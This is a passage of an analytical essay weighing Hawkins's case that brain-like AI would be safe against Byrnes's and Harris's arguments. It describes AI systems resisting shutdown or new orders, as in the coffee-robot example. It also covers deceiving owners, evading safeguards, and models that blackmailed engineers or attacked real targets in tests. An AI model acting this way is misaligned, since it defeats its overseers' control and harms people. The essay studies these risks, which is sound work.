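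The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much Hawkins's point about learning matters. A millionfold increase in thinking, with no extra computing power for experiments, would speed up discovery a thousandfold. A week would then produce roughly 19 years of progress instead of 19,000. Even that may be an overestimate, because the formula lets extra thinking make up for missing experiments without limit. But the slowdown would not reassure Harris, because people would still have no time to notice a mistake and correct it.

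Results on tasks that are hard to check support Hawkins more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which METR asked AI models to design new evaluations for its researchers. The staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends on this kind of judgement, people will continue to determine how fast it advances for some time.

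The evidence from Anthropic shows language models helping to improve language models at a measurable rate. It doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion is coming, and Hawkins does not consider language models intelligent. The speed of improvement does weaken his assurance that people could easily change direction. It doesn't affect his account of drives, because speed doesn't give a machine bad motives.

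### Intuition and mechanism

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins complained that Harris relied on intuition, while he himself relied on knowing how the machine would work. *Nothing to worry about in AGI* quotes the subscribers' part of his episode with Harris, where he had said bluntly that "the people who are worried about existential threats don't understand what intelligence is." He thought they were confusing how humans have treated animals and one another with how an intelligent machine would behave.

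Some people do make that mistake, but Harris's arguments about speed and first attempts don't rely on it. They would apply even to a machine with no human drives, provided it had some goal and pursued it competently. Harris lacks a mechanism, though. He can describe how a disaster might happen, but he can't estimate its likelihood from intuitions about possible minds.

If Hawkins is right about cortical columns, a machine made of them won't get hungry or fear death merely because it has learned a great deal. But his theory limits what he can predict. He says the same tissue can learn about cups, houses or politics, depending on its experience. Chen and Macosko likewise write that the content of the cortex comes mostly from its inputs and training. Someone who knew every detail of a cortical column couldn't predict from it whether a child would grow up speaking Finnish or Portuguese.

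Engineers have had the same trouble with much simpler systems. Chen and Macosko recall a program that was trained to play a boat-racing game by increasing its score. It learned to circle endlessly and collect power-ups instead of winning the race, because this scored more. The program had no old brain or hidden drives. Its makers knew how it learned and what it was trained to increase, but they had not foreseen what it would learn to do.

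Hawkins could reply that this program learned from rewards, whereas a cortical model only learns what the world is like. That distinction is fair for the model alone, but a complete machine must also choose actions, using rules that its designers write or that it learns. Monty's designers wrote the rule that sends its sensor to the handle of a mug, so they have a good idea of what it will do. Nobody could write a rule for every decision in running a laboratory or a company. A machine doing that work would have to learn how to make many of those decisions, and Hawkins couldn't predict them from the design of a column.

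## What happens when a machine is given goals

Hawkins draws on the brain to describe how an intelligent machine might choose between plans. In *A Thousand Brains* he imagines a conversation inside the head of a hungry animal. The old brain wants food. The neocortex replies that it knows two places where there was food before, one along a river and the other across an open field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them, but the old brain associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals that in effect order the neocortex to drop the plan to cross the field.

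In his 2021 review of the book, Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, turned this conversation into a design for a machine. One part, modelled on the neocortex, proposes plans, and a simpler part, which he calls the Judge, approves or rejects them. Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that intelligence and motivation are separate, and he says Hawkins first got him interested in the subject. But he thinks it hardly matters whether the cortical part would be safe by itself, because, as he writes in the latest version of his critique, revised in January 2026, nobody ever planned to build it that way. Hawkins wants machines that do things, such as preparing Mars for a colony, rather than lie in the sun all day. The Judge will determine what they do, and Byrnes couldn't find in the book what rule it should follow.

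### A Judge that can't understand the plans

Byrnes assumes the Judge is a fairly simple program. If it were clever enough to understand the world, it would need motives of its own, and its designers would face the same problem again. As a compromise, one reader suggested a neural network trained only to tell good plans from bad ones. Byrnes thought this was possible, but he didn't know what examples would teach it the difference.

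A simple Judge has to approve plans it can't understand. Suppose the robots on Mars need an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that nobody packed. The Judge has no idea what a lubricant is. Byrnes's solution, which he thinks the brain also uses, is for the Judge to start by favouring the finished colony and then pass that approval backwards. When the cortical part imagines an oxygen machine leading to a colony, the Judge stores a good score for whatever pattern of activity represents the oxygen machine. Textbook learning programs do this with a formula such as:

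new score = old score + ½ × (score of what it leads to − old score)

If the colony scores 100, the oxygen machine's score rises from 0 to 50 the first time, then to 75, and so on towards 100. The gear's score then rises because of the oxygen machine's, and the lubricant's because of the gear's. The robots can now plan sensibly, using a list of scores for patterns that mean nothing to the Judge.

The rule that starts this chain may not match what the designers meant, a failure that AI safety researchers call outer misalignment. Byrnes imagines an artificial chief executive whose Judge favours only a higher share price, because the lawyers insisted on it. For a year or two it makes good business decisions. As it keeps learning, it works out that breaking into the stock exchange's computers would raise the price further than any product could. Anyone who might repair the computers is then an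 obstacle, and the story goes as far as an engineered pandemic. Byrnes admits that most people would see that share price is a bad goal. Choosing a better rule is harder, because any rule simple enough for the Judge will only approximate what we want.

Byrnes also posted the review on Numenta's forum, under the title *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, and one member replied that the rule should be more complicated. Animals have many kinds of reward that draw on several senses, which makes the system harder to fool. The executive could lose points for every lawsuit against the company. This would probably discourage ordinary misconduct, but people sue only over harm they have noticed, so a capable machine could also protect its score by hiding what it did.

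The same member argued that a rogue executive wouldn't be the only powerful machine, because the FBI would have one too. Byrnes asked what code would make the FBI's machine follow orders in both letter and spirit. The member suggested rewarding it for every rogue machine it caught, but conceded that this had similar problems to the share price. Rival machines might still restrain one another, but people could rely on them only if somebody had worked out how to make at least one of them follow orders in letter and spirit.

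Even a perfect rule might not be enough, because the machine plans with the stored scores, which can diverge from the rule. Byrnes calls this inner misalignment. A score is based on the consequences the machine predicted for a plan, and the Judge might have rejected the real consequences if it had evaluated them. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, who favours using the neocortex to thwart the old brain and has a section in *A Thousand Brains* on how this can be done. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan to defeat his own motivation system and still see little risk in giving machines something similar.

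In the later version of the critique, Byrnes adds that this advice contradicts Hawkins's theory, because a neocortex without values can't aspire to overrule the old brain. He suspects that Hawkins assigns the motives he approves of, such as wanting to understand the universe, to the neocortex and leaves hunger and sex to the old brain. Byrnes himself thinks every motive comes ultimately from the steering subsystem. One reason he gives, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, is that if MuZero, a program that learns to play games, always received zero reward, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. If he is right, Hawkins's rebellion is an even better example of drift, because years of learning turned drives supplied by the old brain into a wish to overrule it.

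If engineers left out the old brain, a machine would lack our fear and aggression, but on Byrnes's account it would also lack sympathy and guilt. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can explain what is fair or honourable without caring about it. He thinks the easiest machine to build would have some curiosity and whatever new drive its makers found useful, such as increasing a bank balance.

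### Safeguards against a cleverer machine

Hawkins expects engineers to build in safety features like the automatic brake in his car. Byrnes supports this but asks how they would write one. To prevent self-replication, the danger that worries Hawkins most, engineers could add a module that detects when the machine is copying its own code and stops it. This would be useful early on, when the machine might copy itself by accident. But if the machine later had a reason to copy itself, it would look for ways around the module, and it would be far more intelligent than the module. An automatic brake doesn't face this problem, because the car has no goal that braking would obstruct.

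Engineers could try to make the barrier unbreakable. Byrnes mentions a design by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and colleagues with airtight boxes, lasers, and Faraday cages, which block radio signals. He likes it but thinks it belongs in a heist film. If the barrier can be broken, the machine has to value it, ideally enough to repair it when it breaks, and the designers again need to know what to put in the Judge.

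### The coffee robot

Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine to accept our first request and ignore later ones. Byrnes answers with an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A robot's owner has told it to fetch coffee, and its engineers have made it want only that. The owner is now about to ask for tea instead.

1. The cortical part predicts what will happen. The robot will hear the order, its goal will change to tea, and it will never fetch the coffee.
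2. The Judge still favours coffee, because nobody has changed its goal yet, so it rejects this future.
3. The cortical part looks for an alternative. If the robot switches off its microphone, it won't hear the order and will fetch the coffee.
4. The Judge approves, and the robot switches off its microphone.

This robot ignores its owner because it has an ordinary goal and predicts well, though nobody designed it to do so. The same reasoning would lead it to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch anything without power. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give a machine the same reasons to survive, gain resources and resist changes to its goals. Byrnes credits the claim to the researcher Steve Omohundro.

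This answers Hawkins's question well, but it doesn't address his other point, that the machine would also need the resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. A kitchen robot that won't listen is a nuisance, but its owner can take out the battery. To endanger humanity, it would have to foresee and prevent such moves, which takes far more ability than switching off a microphone.

Members of Numenta's forum thought the example was unfair for a different reason. One said the robot should be rewarded for pleasing its owner, so it would get nothing for making unwanted coffee. Another said a proper Judge would learn from experience along with the cortical part, including that ignoring the owner ends badly. Byrnes agreed that wanting to do whatever the owner wants would be a good goal for a robot, but he didn't think anyone knew how to give a robot that goal.

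Suppose the owner rewards the robot by pressing a button. The robot might come to value the owner's approval, the owner pressing the button, or the button going down. While the owner controls the button, all three could produce the same good behaviour. But a robot that valued approval might deceive its owner when it was unlikely to get caught. One that valued the owner pressing the button might force the owner to press it, and one that valued only the button going down might kill the owner and take the button. Byrnes thinks engineers would need to see inside the robot to find out which of these it valued.

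Byrnes doesn't claim that every goal leads to trouble. In the revised series he writes that instrumental convergence comes from preferences about how the world will turn out, especially weeks or months ahead, because survival and resources need time to help. Engineers could try to build a machine without such preferences, but Byrnes expects that it would achieve little and that a less careful company would soon overtake it. People have a mixture of preferences, and he thinks machines might too, though nobody has yet worked out how. His pessimism here and Hawkins's optimism both depend on guesses about how companies will behave.

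Byrnes also accepts that engineers control today's systems reasonably well by trial and error. They train a system, watch what it does, and switch it off and adjust it if they don't like the result. He expects this to keep working, and to keep making money, until a machine plans well enough to treat the adjustment as an obstacle and hide its intentions.

### Doing without goals

One forum member offered a defence of Hawkins that avoids the Judge. Perhaps Hawkins has in mind a slice of artificial cortex that sits in a dish and answers questions. Someone asks whether it will rain next month, and the cortex predicts rain. The cortex needs no drives because the person supplies the purpose.

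Byrnes was enamoured of this idea for a month or two. He gave it up partly because he came to think it was less safe than it looked, and partly because he doubted that such a machine would be very capable. It could give the first answer that came to mind, but for a harder problem it would have to break the question down, brainstorm and give up on dead ends. He thinks people learn these habits because useful thoughts are rewarding. Accurate prediction can't replace that reward. The prediction "I will move my arm" comes true whenever it makes the arm move, so its accuracy doesn't show whether moving the arm was a good idea.

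The success of language models is some evidence against him, since they learned a great deal just by predicting text. But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mention in *Teaching Claude Why* that AI companies have also greatly expanded the training in which models are rewarded for results.

Byrnes also doubted that people would settle for a machine that only answers questions when they want robots to do the work. He has been right about this so far. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) notes that people increasingly use AI models for long tasks without human supervision.

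### Survival instincts and wants

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reached Hawkins's conclusion two years before his book, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Like Hawkins, they trace the survival instinct to evolution, which AI systems never went through, and they expect them to serve whatever goals we set. Zador and LeCun think we link intelligence with dominance because we are primates. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, whereas the males fight over mates, which suggests that testosterone contributes more to dominance than intelligence does.

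The elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't produce a love of power. But the coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on even though it has neither testosterone nor a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun don't consider a machine that protects itself only to finish a job.

Their premise about evolution may not last either. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes a warning from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels that AI systems able to evolve might be dangerous long before they reached human-level intelligence. Hawkins would presumably agree, since he fears self-replication.

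The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes a more basic objection in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fortnow says a computer follows simple instructions and has no desires, however complicated the results. In his view, an AI system may seem to pursue goals because of how it was trained, but this is not a sign of agency. He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

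Some of his readers asked whether a human brain does anything other than compute, and if not, why its desires should count as real. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because the robot's owner won't get any tea whether the robot really wants coffee or only behaves as if it did.

Fortnow also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can predict from code what every program will do. This is a reason to be wary when Hawkins infers how a machine will behave from knowing how it works. The theorem doesn't prove that AI is unpredictable, though, because engineers can still understand particular programs.

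### What designers got when they chose the motives

Hawkins, Byrnes, Zador and LeCun agree that machines will get their goals from people. Hawkins also assumes that machines will have the goals their designers chose. AI companies have tried for several years to choose their models' motives, so there is now some evidence on whether he is right.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that some earlier models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown when researchers put them into fictional dilemmas. Anthropic hadn't trained Claude to do that. The team concluded that nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of chat, so when the model had to act by itself, it fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, probably including science fiction about rogue machines. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits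 this explanation.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas. Across three tests, this reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1%. The team then trained the model on conversations less like the tests, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This worked equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text.

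It also did better on a broader audit of the model's conduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests had improved the test scores without reducing misconduct in the audit, so a company that looked only at the tests would have thought it had fixed the problem.

These results partly support Hawkins, since designers can shape a model's motives and Anthropic has become better at it. But the team learned what its lessons had taught the model only by testing it afterwards, and it doesn't fully understand why some lessons work better than others. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. This resembles Byrnes's problem with the button, where the same rewards could produce several different goals.

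Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, was more positive in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he called most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

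In July 2026, some models took unsanctioned action online against real people or organisations during a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, of a cybersecurity challenge that the institute gave to several models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project unrelated to the test. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

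Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often decided, for reasons that didn't hold up, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed this and other incidents that summer partly to poor operational security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

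The narrow task resembles the coffee example, although in the AISI test the model overstepped its limits rather than resisting a new order. The gap between what the model said and what it did is more interesting, because Hawkins's theory would lead us to expect it. If a model of the world has no values, a machine can know that an action hurts people and do it anyway, unless something else in the machine gives it a reason not to.

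Hawkins could reply that none of these systems is built like a neocortex. They learned from human writing, so they picked up human motives and stories about murderous computers, whereas a machine that learned by handling mugs would pick up neither. That is a good reason not to apply the percentages to his machines. Byrnes also refuses to extrapolate from language models, but he thinks imitating people is largely why they behave as well as they do, and that a brain-like machine pursuing rewards wouldn't have that advantage.

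The evidence still bears on Hawkins's argument, because his assumption that designers will get the motives they choose is about engineering, not the neocortex. Anthropic's engineers knew what conduct they wanted and could test a working system as often as they liked, but they still got blackmail in the tests, and their first remedy mostly failed. The makers of a cortical machine would face the same difficulty if its Judge had to learn from rewards or examples. Hawkins also insists that an intelligent machine must keep learning throughout its life, so a machine that passed every test at the factory could have different motives a few years later. Byrnes compares the makers to parents, who have some control over a child at home and much less once the child has lived for years in a distant city.
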